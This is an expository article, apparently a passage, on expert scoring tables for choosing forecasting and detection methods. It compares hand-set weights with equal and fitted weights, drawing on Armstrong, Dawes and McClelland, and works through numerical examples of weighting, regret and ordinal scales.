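# Expert Scoring Tables for Choosing Forecasting and Detection Methods, and How They Compare with Fitted Weights

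## What a method scoring table is and what it asks of its authors

An expert scoring table is a grid for choosing among methods. Each row is a method, each column is a property such as accuracy, cost, data needs or response to sudden change, and each cell holds a rating. The user multiplies each rating by a weight for how much the property matters, adds up the products for each method, and picks the method with the highest total. The ratings and weights are hand-assigned, meaning a person sets them by judgement rather than estimating them from past cases with known outcomes. Such a table can help a firm choose a forecasting method, which predicts a quantity such as next quarter's sales, or a detection method, which flags cases such as fraudulent payments or failing machines.

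Two articles in the *Harvard Business Review* are the classic examples. *How to choose the right forecasting technique* (Chambers, Mullick and Smith, 1971) gave managers a fold-out chart with 18 forecasting techniques across the top and six descriptors down the side, including accuracy, applications, data required and cost. They filled it in from their own opinions, according to *Selecting Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001), a review by a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School. Some of the techniques overlapped (regression and econometric methods had separate columns), and the descriptors mixed objectives with conditions, so managers could not simply add up a column. The journal sold over 210,000 reprints of the article in the following 17 years.

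Georgoff and Murdick's "Manager's Guide to Forecasting" (1986) was larger, rating 20 methods on 16 criteria, or 320 cells in all. It cited ten empirical studies. Even if each study had settled ten cells, which is a generous assumption, the other 220 would have rested only on the two men's judgement. Armstrong counts the article as an early attempt to draw guidelines from research, but concludes that Georgoff and Murdick relied mainly on their opinions.

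A decade later Weber (1996), in *The Selection of Forecasting Methods and Software with the AHP*, carried the idea through to one number per method. The AHP, or analytic hierarchy process, is a procedure in which people compare criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9, and a calculation turns their answers into weights. Weber sorted the criteria into three groups. Structural factors (forecasting horizon, data pattern, data requirements) received a weight of 0.6. Technical factors (data preparation, flexibility, accuracy) received 0.2, and so did supplementary factors (comprehensibility, relevance of the results, costs). Each method then received grades, some as low as "unsatisfactory" and some as high as "very good", which the procedure converts into fractions of the highest possible rating. Some of the totals were:

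| Method | Total |
|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing (an average of past values that favours recent ones) | 0.948 |
| Moving average | 0.936 |
| Census X-11 (a seasonal decomposition) | 0.908 |
| Classical decomposition | 0.888 |
| Mean of all past values | 0.852 |

Accuracy shares its group's weight of 0.2 with two other criteria, so it carries less than a fifth of the total weight. The total scores of the top two methods differ by 0.012. Weber adapted the example from case studies in sport and medical centres, the pharmaceutical industry and elsewhere. He did not compare the ranking with the errors the methods later made.

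### Properties, directions, scores and weights

Anyone who draws up such a table has to supply the properties that matter, the direction in which each one works, the cell scores, and the weights. These call for different kinds of knowledge, so an author can know one well and be guessing at another.

A review can describe the properties of methods without scoring them. Ciarli, Coad and Rafols (2015), in *Quantitative Analysis of Technology Futures*, classified 22 techniques for studying the future of technology along four dimensions, including whether a technique describes or prescribes and whether it gathers data or draws inferences from it. They declined to say which techniques were best because they knew of no systematic way to compare them.

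Most authors who go further must decide whether to score accuracy alone or to mix it with cost and ease of use. Mixing makes sense because, as Armstrong points out, an accurate method is of little use if people in an organisation reject or misapply it. In his 1995 survey with Yokum, 322 researchers, educators, practitioners and decision makers rated the importance of 13 criteria on a seven-point scale. Accuracy came first with an average of 6.20, but timeliness had 5.89, ease of interpretation 5.69 and ease of use 5.54, and even the lowest, theoretical relevance, had 4.40. If each average were divided by the sum of all 13 to produce weights, accuracy would get about 9% of the total, compared with 7.7% under equal weights. The survey was not designed to produce weights, but the calculation shows how easily a long list of sensible criteria can outweigh the one rated most important. Mixing also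 makes a table harder to check, because a rating for accuracy can be tested against forecast errors, but there is no similar test for a total that blends accuracy with cost and comprehensibility.

Direction is often the best supported of the four. It is obvious for cost, but it takes evidence to know which methods gain and which lose from a series feature, meaning a measurable property of the data such as trend, seasonality or noise. *Evidence for the selection of forecasting methods* (2000) credits Reid as among the first to argue that the relative accuracy of methods changes with the properties of the series, and says that comparisons such as the M-Competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, tend to support this. If relative accuracy did not change in this way, one method would suit every series and there would be no need to match methods to situations.

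The best-documented finding in Armstrong's review is that large changes favor causal methods over naive ones such as extrapolation. Extrapolation projects a series forward from its own past, while a causal model uses estimated relations between the series and the things that drive it. Where changes were small, causal methods beat naive ones in nine comparisons, tied in six and lost in six. In long-term forecasts, where changes are large, they won all seven comparisons. A later count by Allen and Fildes gave causal methods 34 wins and 21 losses at short horizons, and 58 wins and 20 losses at longer ones.

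That is decent evidence that causal models gain ground as change grows. It does not show whether a causal model should score 4 and extrapolation 1, or 4 and 3, because a count of wins leaves out the size of each win. Yet the author has to write a number in the cell, and that number is often an average of a few opinions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda on predicting advances in artificial intelligence, includes such a table. Experts gave extrapolation a mean of 4.07 for importance and 4.4 for feasibility. They gave forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to make the best predictions, 2.99 for importance and 3.93 for feasibility. Between two and eight people scored each method, and neither column rates accuracy.

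Cell scores can be measurements even when the weights are opinions. Badulescu, Hameri and Cheikhrouhou (2021), in *Evaluating demand forecasting models using multi-criteria decision-making approach*, compared five models for a plastic bag manufacturer in southern Spain. Each model used 36 months of sales to forecast the next 12, and the researchers filled the cells with seven measures of forecast error. These measures ranked the models differently. ARIMA, a standard time-series model, had a mean error of 1.3 thousand bags, against 36.9 thousand for Holt-Winters, a form of exponential smoothing that follows trend and season. But positive and negative errors cancel in a mean error. When the sign is ignored, ARIMA missed by an average of 112 thousand bags a month and Holt-Winters by 76 thousand.

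To settle such conflicts, somebody has to judge how much each measure counts. Two of the authors compared the seven measures in pairs, and their answers gave a weight of 0.308 to the mean absolute percentage error (the average miss as a percentage of the actual value) and 0.046 to the mean error. They then allowed for the overlap between measures, again by judgement, which lowered the weight of the mean absolute percentage error to 0.185 and raised that of the mean absolute error from 0.098 to 0.184. Their comparisons passed the procedure's consistency check, with a ratio of 0.0935 against a limit of 0.1, but the check only tests whether a person's comparisons agree with one another, not whether their priorities are right. Wrong priorities would hardly have mattered in this case, because ARIMA forecasts that three experts had jointly adjusted were best on six of the seven measures, and a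 method with that record will come first under almost any weights.

### A worked example

Weights matter when no method is best on everything. Suppose a firm rates three methods from 1 to 5 on short-term accuracy, response to change and cheapness, with 5 always the most desirable. The total for each method is the sum of weight times score:

| Method | Short-term accuracy (weight 0.5) | Response to change (weight 0.3) | Cheapness (weight 0.2) | Total |
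|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Causal model | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Expert panel | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 |

For extrapolation, the sum is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.6. The causal model has the highest sum, 3.8. The expert panel's sum cannot exceed the causal model's under any weights, because the panel scores lower on one property and no higher on the others.

The choice between the other two methods is close and depends on the weight given to response to change. The causal model trails extrapolation by one point on accuracy and one on cheapness, and leads by three on response to change. If *w* is the weight on response to change, the other two weights add up to 1 − *w*, so the causal model's lead is 3*w* − (1 − *w*), or 4*w* − 1. It wins whenever *w* is above 0.25. If 0.1 of the weight is moved from response to change to accuracy, extrapolation wins by 4.0 to 3.8.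 Extrapolation would also have won if the firm had given the causal model a 3 for response to change, because the model's total would have been 3.5. Relabelling the steps of the scale can also reverse the order. Few people could confidently justify a weight of 0.3 over 0.2, or a score of 4 over 3, yet either change would reverse the decision in this example.

### Armstrong's six ways of selecting a method

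In his review, Armstrong describes six ways to choose a method, one of which is rating methods against criteria. The easiest is convenience, which means using whatever method is at hand. He accepts this in the common situation where little is likely to change and errors do little harm, but warns that people trained in a technique tend to apply it to everything.

Market popularity, or doing what others do, is a worse way to choose a method. Dalrymple's survey of 134 American companies found that 44.8% regularly used the opinions of their sales force and 3.7% used Box-Jenkins, a family of statistical models for time series. Such surveys show which methods people use, but not how well they work. Practitioners may also rarely use methods that experts recommend. To forecast competitors' actions, 7% of practitioners used role-playing, in which people act out the parties to a conflict, while 61%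 of forecasting experts favoured it.

Statistical criteria, such as significance tests, help with narrow questions, such as whether an extrapolation needs a seasonal adjustment, but they cannot compare very different methods, such as a panel of experts and a regression. Analysts can compare such methods by their track records, running each one on past data from the situation at hand and comparing the errors. This removes the need to generalise from other people's research. Armstrong cautions that the work is expensive, that organisations seldom do it well, and that a record from calm years may mislead in turbulent ones. He found only two studies of whether selecting methods by track record is worthwhile. Both gave encouraging results but covered only extrapolation methods.

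He himself prefers guidelines from prior research. He condensed them into a flow chart that leads to one of ten methods through questions such as whether there are enough objective data, whether large changes are likely, and whether the decision makers are in conflict. The chart has no scores or weights, so he had to supply only the directions. In the chart, he recommends combining methods when several look useful.

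The scoring table belongs to the remaining way, which Armstrong calls structured judgment and considers promising. He says the forecaster should list the criteria before looking at the methods, then ask several experts for formal written ratings. The experts should know the methods, know the situation or receive a written description of it, have no reason to favour any method, and rate the methods independently. The 1971 fold-out chart could not have met the condition that experts know the situation, because it was written for every reader of a magazine.

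Armstrong's evidence that structure helps comes from job interviews. A 1997 review by Campion, Palmer and Campion covered 80 years of published research and found that structuring an interview made it a more reliable and valid guide to the candidate. Armstrong acknowledges that none of this evidence came from studies of forecasting. He proposed an experiment that would take situations in which researchers already know the best method, hide the answer, and test whether forecasters who follow a structured procedure choose better than equally experienced forecasters who do not.

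The analogy with interviews is reasonable but incomplete. An interviewer rates a candidate in the room, whereas an expert filling in a table often rates a method in general, for series nobody has yet seen. The interview research also compares structured judgement with unstructured judgement, so it doesn't rule out that a table could beat a manager's hunch and still do worse than using one decent method every time.

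### Rivals, regret and trust

*Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) recommends testing methods against reasonable alternatives in the situations where people will use them. The same standard can apply to a way of choosing methods, and a scoring table has three natural alternatives.

The simplest way to choose a method is to apply one default to every case. Fildes (1989), in *Evaluation of Aggregate and Individual Forecast Method Selection Rules*, calls this aggregate selection and contrasts it with individual selection, in which the forecaster identifies the appropriate method for each series. A table with one fixed set of scores and weights is much like a default, because it gives the same answer every time. It can adapt only if its scores or weights change with the features of the series.

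A second alternative keeps the properties and the scores but weights the properties equally. In the worked example, this gives extrapolation 3.33, the causal model 3.67 and the panel 3.00, so choosing weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 did not change the ranking. The third alternative is fitted weights, which an analyst estimates from past cases with known outcomes. Equal and fitted weights can also apply to the forecasts themselves. Selection uses the output of one method, while combination averages the outputs of several. If extrapolation predicts sales of 100 and the causal model predicts 120, an equal-weights combination predicts 110.

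Analysts can also choose a method by its measured performance, without a table of opinions. *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (2025) is a recent example, and relates its procedure to Wald's sequential test, a way of weighing evidence as each new observation arrives. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast against what happened, which makes it quite different from a scoring table.

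Any comparison among these approaches has to be out-of-sample, meaning that it uses cases that played no part in setting the scores, rules or weights. Otherwise the approach that can fit past data most closely will look best. Fildes made such a comparison with two forecasting methods and counts of telephone lines in 263 localities. He fitted the methods on periods 1 to 24, chose between them by their errors in periods 25 to 48, and judged the choices on periods 49 to 70. By Armstrong's account, using one method for all localities did as well as choosing separately for each when forecasting up to six periods ahead, but had about 6% more error at twelve months. The plastic bag study had no final test of this kind. Its cell scores came from the fourth year of sales, so checking whether the winner was a good choice would have required a fifth year.

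These comparisons use regret, which is the extra error or loss from the chosen method compared with the best one available. In invented figures for the firm in the worked example, extrapolation misses by 5% in an ordinary month and the causal model by 6%, while in a month of sudden change they miss by 20% and 10%. The panel is worse than both in either kind of month. The table picks the causal model, so the firm's regret is one percentage point in ordinary months and zero in the others. If the firm used extrapolation by default, its regret would be zero in ordinary months and ten points in the others. If one month in five brings a sudden change, average regret is 0.8 points with the table and 2.0 with the default. If it is one month in twenty, the figures are 0.95 and 0.5, so the default is the better policy. The two policies have equal regret when about 9% of months bring a sudden change.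 The weight of 0.3 on response to change therefore includes a guess about how often such months occur, which the firm could count in its own records.

When experts rate things that nobody can measure, their ratings may be the only numbers available. *Comparing Efficiency of Expert Data Aggregation Methods* (2019) reports one way to check them, which is to call a result legitimate if it matches the decision maker's own independent choice. This would be a poor test for forecasting and detection, because a table that always agreed with the decision maker would repeat the decision maker's mistakes, and the actual outcomes usually become known eventually.

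Trusting a scoring table means expecting lower regret from following it than from using a default method, equal weights, or fitted weights, and finding the resources it requires acceptable. Those resources include the experts' time, which is considerable for a grid of 320 cells. A default method takes hardly any work once someone has picked it. Fitted weights require past cases with known outcomes, which a firm with a new product or a new kind of fraud may not have.

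## Why hand-set weights can predict as well as fitted ones

A firm that has no past cases must set its weights by hand. Psychologists who study prediction have found that hand-set weights often predict almost as well as fitted ones, and sometimes better. The classic account is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). It covers predictions about people, such as which applicants will do well in graduate school, but it uses the same weighted sum as a scoring table.

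Dawes calls such a sum a linear model. The model is proper if an analyst chose the weights to best predict a known outcome, as in regression. Otherwise it is improper, whether the weights are set by intuition, all equal, or drawn at random.

One of his improper models predicts marital happiness from the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting, so its weights are +1 and −1. In data on 42 couples from Missouri, 28 of the 30 happy couples made love more often than they fought, while all 12 unhappy couples fought more often. When 27 people in Oregon kept the same counts, the difference correlated 0.40 with how happy they said they were. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.)

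### Judges, random weights and equal weights

Psychologists already knew that regression usually predicts at least as well as an expert who has the same numbers. Meehl had reviewed about 20 comparisons in 1954. *On ignoring scientific evidence* (Hogarth, 2006) cites a later review of 136 studies, in which Grove and colleagues found that experts predicted better in a few studies but were not systematically better at any type of task. Dawes wanted to know how much of the models' advantage came from their weights.

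He and Corrigan had collected five examples. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used the 11 scores of a personality questionnaire to predict whether doctors would diagnose each of 861 psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic. In two others, 80 students at the University of Illinois and 41 at the University of Oregon predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from 10 measures such as test scores and ratings by peers. The fourth concerned the ratings that Oregon's psychology faculty later gave to 111 of its own graduate students. The predictors were an entrance test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college, and the judge was the admissions committee, whose ratings Dawes could compare for only 23 students. In the last, a laboratory experiment, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, eccentricity and greyness. These are the correlations between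 predictions and outcomes:

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, out-of-sample | Best weights for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
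| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

To model a judge, an analyst fits a regression to the judge's predictions instead of the real outcomes, then uses the resulting weights in place of the judge. These models beat the judges in all five examples. In 1971 Dawes explained this by saying that a model captures the judge's valid principles and leaves out the effects of boredom, headaches and fatigue. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), he admitted, "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to build 10,000 models for each example with random weights, fixing only the signs so that each predictor counted in the right direction. On average these did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than either.

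The judges' weights therefore held little useful information beyond their signs. This casts some doubt on the value of assigning weights by hand, although Dawes inferred the judges' weights from their predictions rather than asking for them directly.

Equal weights must predict better than the average random model. Suppose an analyst rescales *M* predictors so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they correlate with the outcome by an average of *c* and with each other by an average of ρ. Their sum correlates with the outcome by *Mc*/√(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1)ρ), which is larger than *c* whenever *c* is positive and ρ is below 1. For example, if four uncorrelated predictors each correlate 0.2 with the outcome, their sum correlates 0.4 with it. The same formula applies when the predictors are themselves random models, whose average is the equal-weights model.

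Equal weights also predicted better than regression weights tested out of sample in three of the four examples where Dawes reports both results. He attributes this to a shortage of cases. The grade predictions had nine students per predictor, whereas the psychiatric data, where regression did much better, had 78 patients per score.

Sometimes a single property can predict as well as a fitted model. Libby asked 43 loan officers to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and on average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. According to Dawes, regression models in other studies of the task were right about 78% of the time, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone, which needs no weights, was right 80% of the time. The difference between the ratio and the regression models is about one firm in 60.

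Experts are still needed to choose the predictors, measure them and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. Hogarth points out that nobody had another way to measure those features.

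### Why errors in the weights cost so little

*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) explains that small errors in the weights reduce accuracy very little. With a single standardised predictor, missing the best weight by *d* adds *d*² to the share of the outcome's variance that the prediction leaves unexplained. If the best weight is 0.9 and the user sets it to 0.8, the prediction explains 0.1², or 1%, less of the variance. Dawes calls this small change in accuracy near the best weights a flat maximum.

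With several predictors, the question is how closely the hand-weighted sum tracks the best one. Let *w* be the list of best weights, *v* the hand-set weights and **R** the table of correlations among the standardised predictors. The correlation between the two sums is

*r* = *w*′**R***v* / √(*w*′**R***w* · *v*′**R***v*)

With four uncorrelated predictors, best weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and hand-set weights of 1, the numerator is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1. In the denominator, *w*′**R***w* is the sum of the squared best weights, 0.30, and *v*′**R***v* is 4, so *r* is 1/√(0.30 × 4), or 0.91. If every pair of predictors has a correlation of 0.5, *r* rises to 0.98, because correlated predictors can substitute for each other. The hand-weighted sum's correlation with the outcome is *r* times that of the best sum, so an *r* of 0.91 would reduce a correlation of 0.50 to 0.46.

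Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) derived the lowest possible correlation, *r*, between equally weighted and optimally weighted scores. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) gives their formula for *k* predictors that all correlate by ρ as *r*² = (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*. This minimum occurs when the optimal weighting puts all the weight on one predictor. For four predictors, the lowest *r* is 0.50 if they are uncorrelated and 0.79 if they correlate 0.5. For ten uncorrelated predictors it is 0.32, so equal weights can do worse with a long list than with a short one.

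Wainer went further and argued that unequal weights are very rarely worth using for prediction. He assumed that the best weights of *k* uncorrelated predictors are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and calculated that setting them all to 0.5 loses less than *k*/96 of the variance on average. But his integral leaves out the density of the uniform distribution, which is 2 on an interval half a unit wide, so the expected loss is *k*/48. He adds that the result holds for any interval of this width. With four predictors and best weights between 0 and 0.5, the best weights explain 33% of the variance on average, and equal weights lose about 8 of those 33 points, or a quarter, which is not negligible for someone with plenty of data.

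### How many cases fitted weights need

Equal weights are biased because they differ from the best weights by an amount that more data will not reduce. Fitted weights have estimation error because regression fits some of the noise in its sample, but this error shrinks as the sample grows. At the break-even sample size, the bias and the estimation error add equally to prediction error.

Take an outcome with a variance of 1, of which the best weights would explain a share *R*². The equal-weights sum explains *r*²*R*², so its bias costs *R*²(1 − *r*²). Each number that an analyst estimates from *n* cases adds roughly (1 − *R*²)/*n* to the average squared error on new cases. Regression estimates *k* weights. The equal-weights model estimates one number, the slope that converts the sum into a prediction. The two methods have the same expected error when

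*k*(1 − *R*²)/*n* = *R*²(1 − *r*²) + (1 − *R*²)/*n*

and solving for *n* gives

*n*\* = (*k* − 1)(1 − *R*²) / (*R*²(1 − *r*²))

With the four best weights used above, the break-even samples are:

| Share of variance the best weights explain | Uncorrelated predictors | All intercorrelations 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 162 cases | 702 cases |
| 25% | 54 cases | 234 cases |
| 50% | 18 cases | 78 cases |

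Regression needs more cases when the outcome is hard to predict and when equal weights are already close to the best ones. The derivation assumes a linear relation, independent noise of constant size, a sample much larger than the number of predictors, and new cases from the same population as the old. The 18 in the table is therefore only a rough guide, and it also assumes that the user has standardised the predictors and given them the right signs.

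The formula agrees well with the simulations in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights* (Ayres, 2020). Ayres built ten artificial populations with four predictors each, drew 1,000 samples of 150 cases and 1,000 of 200 from each population, and tested the weights on the full population. Regression explained more variance than equal weights in 16 of the 20 conditions. The other four came from two populations in which equal weights were optimal. In one of those populations, the estimation error in the formula implies that regression should explain 17.3% of the variance with 150 cases and 17.7% with 200, and the simulations gave 17.4% and 17.7%.

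The formula gives a break-even point below 60 cases in the other eight populations. Ayres deliberately chose large samples because earlier work had already favoured equal weights in small ones. Regression's 16 wins are therefore what the theory predicts.

Ayres also found that regression's lead grew when the predictors overlapped more. This seems to contradict the rise from 0.91 to 0.98 in my four-weight example, but that example would be misleading here because it keeps the best weights fixed, whereas Ayres fixed each predictor's correlation with the outcome.

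When predictors overlap, a weak one adds little to the others, and its best weight can be negative. In a population where two predictors correlate 0.4 with the outcome, two others correlate 0.2 with it, and every pair of predictors correlates 0.5, the best weights are 0.32 for each strong predictor and −0.08 for each weak one.

Dawes's data fit the formula less closely. After a standard correction for overfitting, the break-even point is about 93 cases for the psychiatric diagnoses and about 107 for the grades. As expected, regression predicted better for the diagnoses, which had 861 cases, and worse for the grades, which had 90. For the faculty ratings, the break-even point is only about 35. Dawes fitted those weights on half of the 111 students, so regression should have been slightly ahead. It did worse, 0.38 to 0.48, but a single split of such a small sample is a noisy test.

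### Disagreement over the sample size

Published rules of thumb for how many cases regression needs to beat equal weights vary widely. Dawes wrote in 1979 that it may need 15 or 20 per predictor. Ayres cites studies that put the threshold at 120 or 200 cases in total. In the simulations in Newman's *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies* (1977), equal weights beat fitted weights only when the true weights were all positive and fairly similar and the sample had fewer than about 50 cases.

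Dana and Dawes (2004) gave the most demanding rule in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, advising against regression unless the error is extremely small by the standards of social science or there are more than 100 cases per predictor. They had drawn samples from large real and synthetic data sets, derived several kinds of weights from each sample, and checked which weights predicted best across the whole set. Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, partly replicated the study with parameters restricted to a range he considered plausible for social science. He concluded nearly the opposite, that researchers should keep using ordinary regression except in the very rare case where they have strong prior knowledge of how the parameters are related.

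No single ratio of cases to predictors is right for every problem, since the break-even samples in the table range from about 5 to 175 cases per predictor. Dana and Dawes's rule suits weak predictors that overlap heavily. Investment portfolios are an extreme case because returns are noisy and there are many weights to estimate. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's calculation that an analyst would need five centuries of data before optimised weights for 50 assets reliably beat equal shares.

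In *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018), a statistician objects that equal weights ignore the data, and that more data should lead to a richer model. He accepts that equal weights can predict better than fitted weights when data are scarce, and suggests that an analyst with very few cases should use all of them to test a simple rule rather than fit one. A firm with a dozen past cases could use them all to test its scoring table.

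Some methods compromise between equal and fitted weights. Newman recommends ridge regression, which adds a small positive number to the diagonal of the predictors' correlation table before solving for the weights. This makes the weights less erratic, and in his simulations it always beat ordinary regression. The statistician Andrew Gelman proposes another compromise in a blog post named after Dawes's article, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. He would start by assuming that the weights are close to one another, then use the data to adjust how much they differ, though he had not tried it.

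### Rounded weights

Fitted weights can also be deliberately simplified, as in the select-regress-and-round procedure from *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung and colleagues, 2017). An analyst uses past cases to select a few predictors, runs a regression on them, then rescales the weights and rounds them to small whole numbers that a person can add up mentally. For decisions about releasing defendants before trial, these simple rules outperformed judges and matched random forests (a machine-learning method) that used all the available information. Jung and colleagues found similar results across 22 other data sets.

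The formula for *r* helps explain why rounding does little harm. Multiplying the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 by 7.5 and rounding gives 3, 2, 2 and 1. With uncorrelated predictors, the rounded sum correlates 0.99 with the best weighted sum. But the data were already used to choose the predictors, their signs and their approximate importance. An expert who writes down 3, 2, 2 and 1 from opinion produces a table that looks the same but doesn't use the data for any of those choices.

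### From predictors to methods

Dawes's models predict an outcome for every case, while a scoring table is used to choose one method. McClelland argues that this difference undermines the case for equal weights. Weights affect the choice only among methods that no rival matches or beats on every property. Among these, a method that is better than another on one property is worse on some other property, for example more accurate but more expensive. The properties are therefore negatively correlated, whereas the results above depend on zero or positive correlations. If every pair of properties in the four-weight example has a correlation of −0.3, the equally weighted sum correlates only 0.53 with the best weighted sum.

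Dawes's favourite success story is a choice of this kind, made in Denver in the 1970s. The police wanted a bullet more likely to stop an attacker, and opponents feared that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which properties mattered and had ballistics experts rate 80 bullets on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the properties equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city adopted it.

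McClelland reanalysed the ratings using two properties, stopping power and low severity of injury. Only three of the 80 bullets could rank first under some choice of weights. Equal weights select one that scores 0.28 on stopping power and 0.86 on low injury. If the city's true weight on stopping power were 0.7, this bullet would score 0.45 overall, 35% less than the best bullet's 0.70. Equal weights settled the political dispute and improved on the old bullet, but they could still have been a poor choice for a city that valued one property much more than the other.

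The loss was smaller in an example from the Automobile Club of Southern California, which had weighted 11 properties of cars. Equal weights picked a car that scored 59 points under the club's own weights, while the best of the 24 cars scored 68. Weights based only on the rank order of the properties picked the best car. Similarly, McClelland calculated the effect of wrong weights for two properties with a moderate trade-off. If the true weight is 0.25, any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 achieves at least 95% of the attainable value, whereas swapping the weights 0.75 and 0.25 loses 40%. An author who can confidently rank the properties should therefore base the weights on that ranking.

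McClelland's "true" weights are the decision maker's priorities, which cannot be estimated from forecast errors. A firm that cares only about accuracy could in principle fit its weights by treating each method as a case and its measured error as the outcome. But Georgoff and Murdick's grid has 20 methods and 16 criteria, or 1.25 cases per predictor, which is far too few for regression. The firm would need the methods' errors on many different series.

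A wrong sign does far more harm than crude weights. Reversing the sign of the largest weight cuts *r* from 0.91 to 0.18 in the uncorrelated example, and from 0.98 to 0.68 with intercorrelations of 0.5. Dawes requires each predictor to relate to the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others, and properties of methods can easily violate this condition. A method that responds quickly to change is useful when sales shift suddenly, but on a stable series it reacts to noise. A table that gives quick response a positive weight for every series will therefore have the wrong sign for some of them.

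Leaving out properties also makes predictions worse. Omitting the most important of the four uncorrelated properties lowers *r* from 0.91 to 0.63. Graefe, whose work Gelman quotes, replaced the fitted weights in nine established models for forecasting American elections with equal ones. This reduced the error by 4% on average over the ten elections from 1976 to 2012. An equal-weights model using the variables from all nine had 29% less error than the most accurate of the original regressions, so the extra variables appear to have mattered much more than the weights.

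But adding properties does not always improve predictions. Dawes ended his 1972 paper by asking how weak a predictor must be before giving it an equal weight does harm. In the uncorrelated example, the property with a true weight of 0.1 is too weak, because dropping it raises *r* from 0.91 to 0.95. Adding four irrelevant properties to the original four lowers *r* to 0.65, and a table with 16 criteria may easily contain four irrelevant ones.

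The theorems also don't account for errors in the cell scores. Dawes's predictors were test results, grades and counts, and Einhorn's doctors had the slides in front of them. The cells in a method table, however, are often opinions about how a method generally behaves. If the errors in the four uncorrelated properties are independent and vary as much as the true values, *r* drops from 0.91 to 0.65. It drops to 0.41 if an expert who likes a method raises all of its scores, because errors in the same direction don't cancel when the user adds them up.

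## What adding up ratings assumes

A scoring table adds ratings together as if they were amounts, however a firm sets its weights. But an expert who gives a method 4 out of 5 may mean only that it is better than one rated 3 and worse than one rated 5.

### Ordinal and interval scales

An ordinal scale records only order. An interval scale also has equal steps. On the Celsius scale, for example, the difference between 2°C and 3°C equals the difference between 4°C and 5°C. Larroulet Philippi's *Against Prohibition*, a philosophical paper on measurement, explains the distinction through the ways a scale can be renumbered without losing information. Any renumbering that keeps the order works for an ordinal scale, so 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could become 1, 7, 8, 15, 23. An interval scale allows only changes of the form *y* = *a* + *bx*, with *b* positive, because the steps must stay equal.

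A sum of ordinal ratings has no fixed meaning because relabeling the ratings can reorder the totals, even if the ratings themselves stay in the same order. In the three-method example, the only 5 is extrapolation's rating for short-term accuracy. If the firm calls the top rating 6 instead, the order of the ratings doesn't change, but extrapolation's total rises from 3.6 to 4.1 and overtakes the causal model's 3.8. The causal model then leads only if response to change has a weight above 0.36, up from 0.25, assuming accuracy and cheapness stay weighted in the ratio 5 to 2.

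The choice of numeric labels can also change rankings in schemes used in practice. Hillson (2019) describes a scheme for project risks that a small group of consultants developed in the mid-1990s, partly by trial and error. Probability scores rise evenly (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9), impact scores double at each level (0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8), and the user multiplies the two. A risk with low probability and very high impact scores 0.24, while one with medium probability and high impact scores 0.20. If impact used the same evenly spaced numbers as probability, the second risk would rank higher, with 0.35 against 0.27.

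Many methodologists say ordinal ratings should never be averaged. A recent radiotherapy report, *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), multiplies three such ratings to score each possible failure, though it acknowledges that the multiplication is not formally valid unless the numbers correspond to well-defined intervals.

Larroulet Philippi thinks a blanket ban goes too far, because some comparisons hold under every relabelling. One group's average is higher under any labels if its share of ratings at or below each level is never larger than the other group's, and is smaller for at least one level. In a scoring table, weights take the place of these shares. The causal model has 0.2 of its weight on ratings of 3 or below and none on ratings of 2 or below, whereas the expert panel has 0.7 and 0.5. The causal model therefore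 scores higher than the panel whatever numbers the firm gives the five levels. It isn't guaranteed to score higher than extrapolation, which has more weight on both the lowest and highest ratings.

Even there, the firm does not need to believe that all the steps are equal. If the lower steps are worth one point each and the step from 4 to 5 is worth *s*, extrapolation's total is 3.1 + 0.5*s*, and the causal model leads as long as *s* is below 1.4. An expert might be able to say whether going from good to excellent accuracy is worth at least 40% more than going from fair to good, which is easier than defending every number on the scale.

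### Properties that depend on each other

Besides equal steps, adding up ratings requires that the value of one property not depend on the level of another. Decision analysts call this condition preferential independence. For example, an extra point for low cost must be worth as much in an inaccurate method as in an accurate one.

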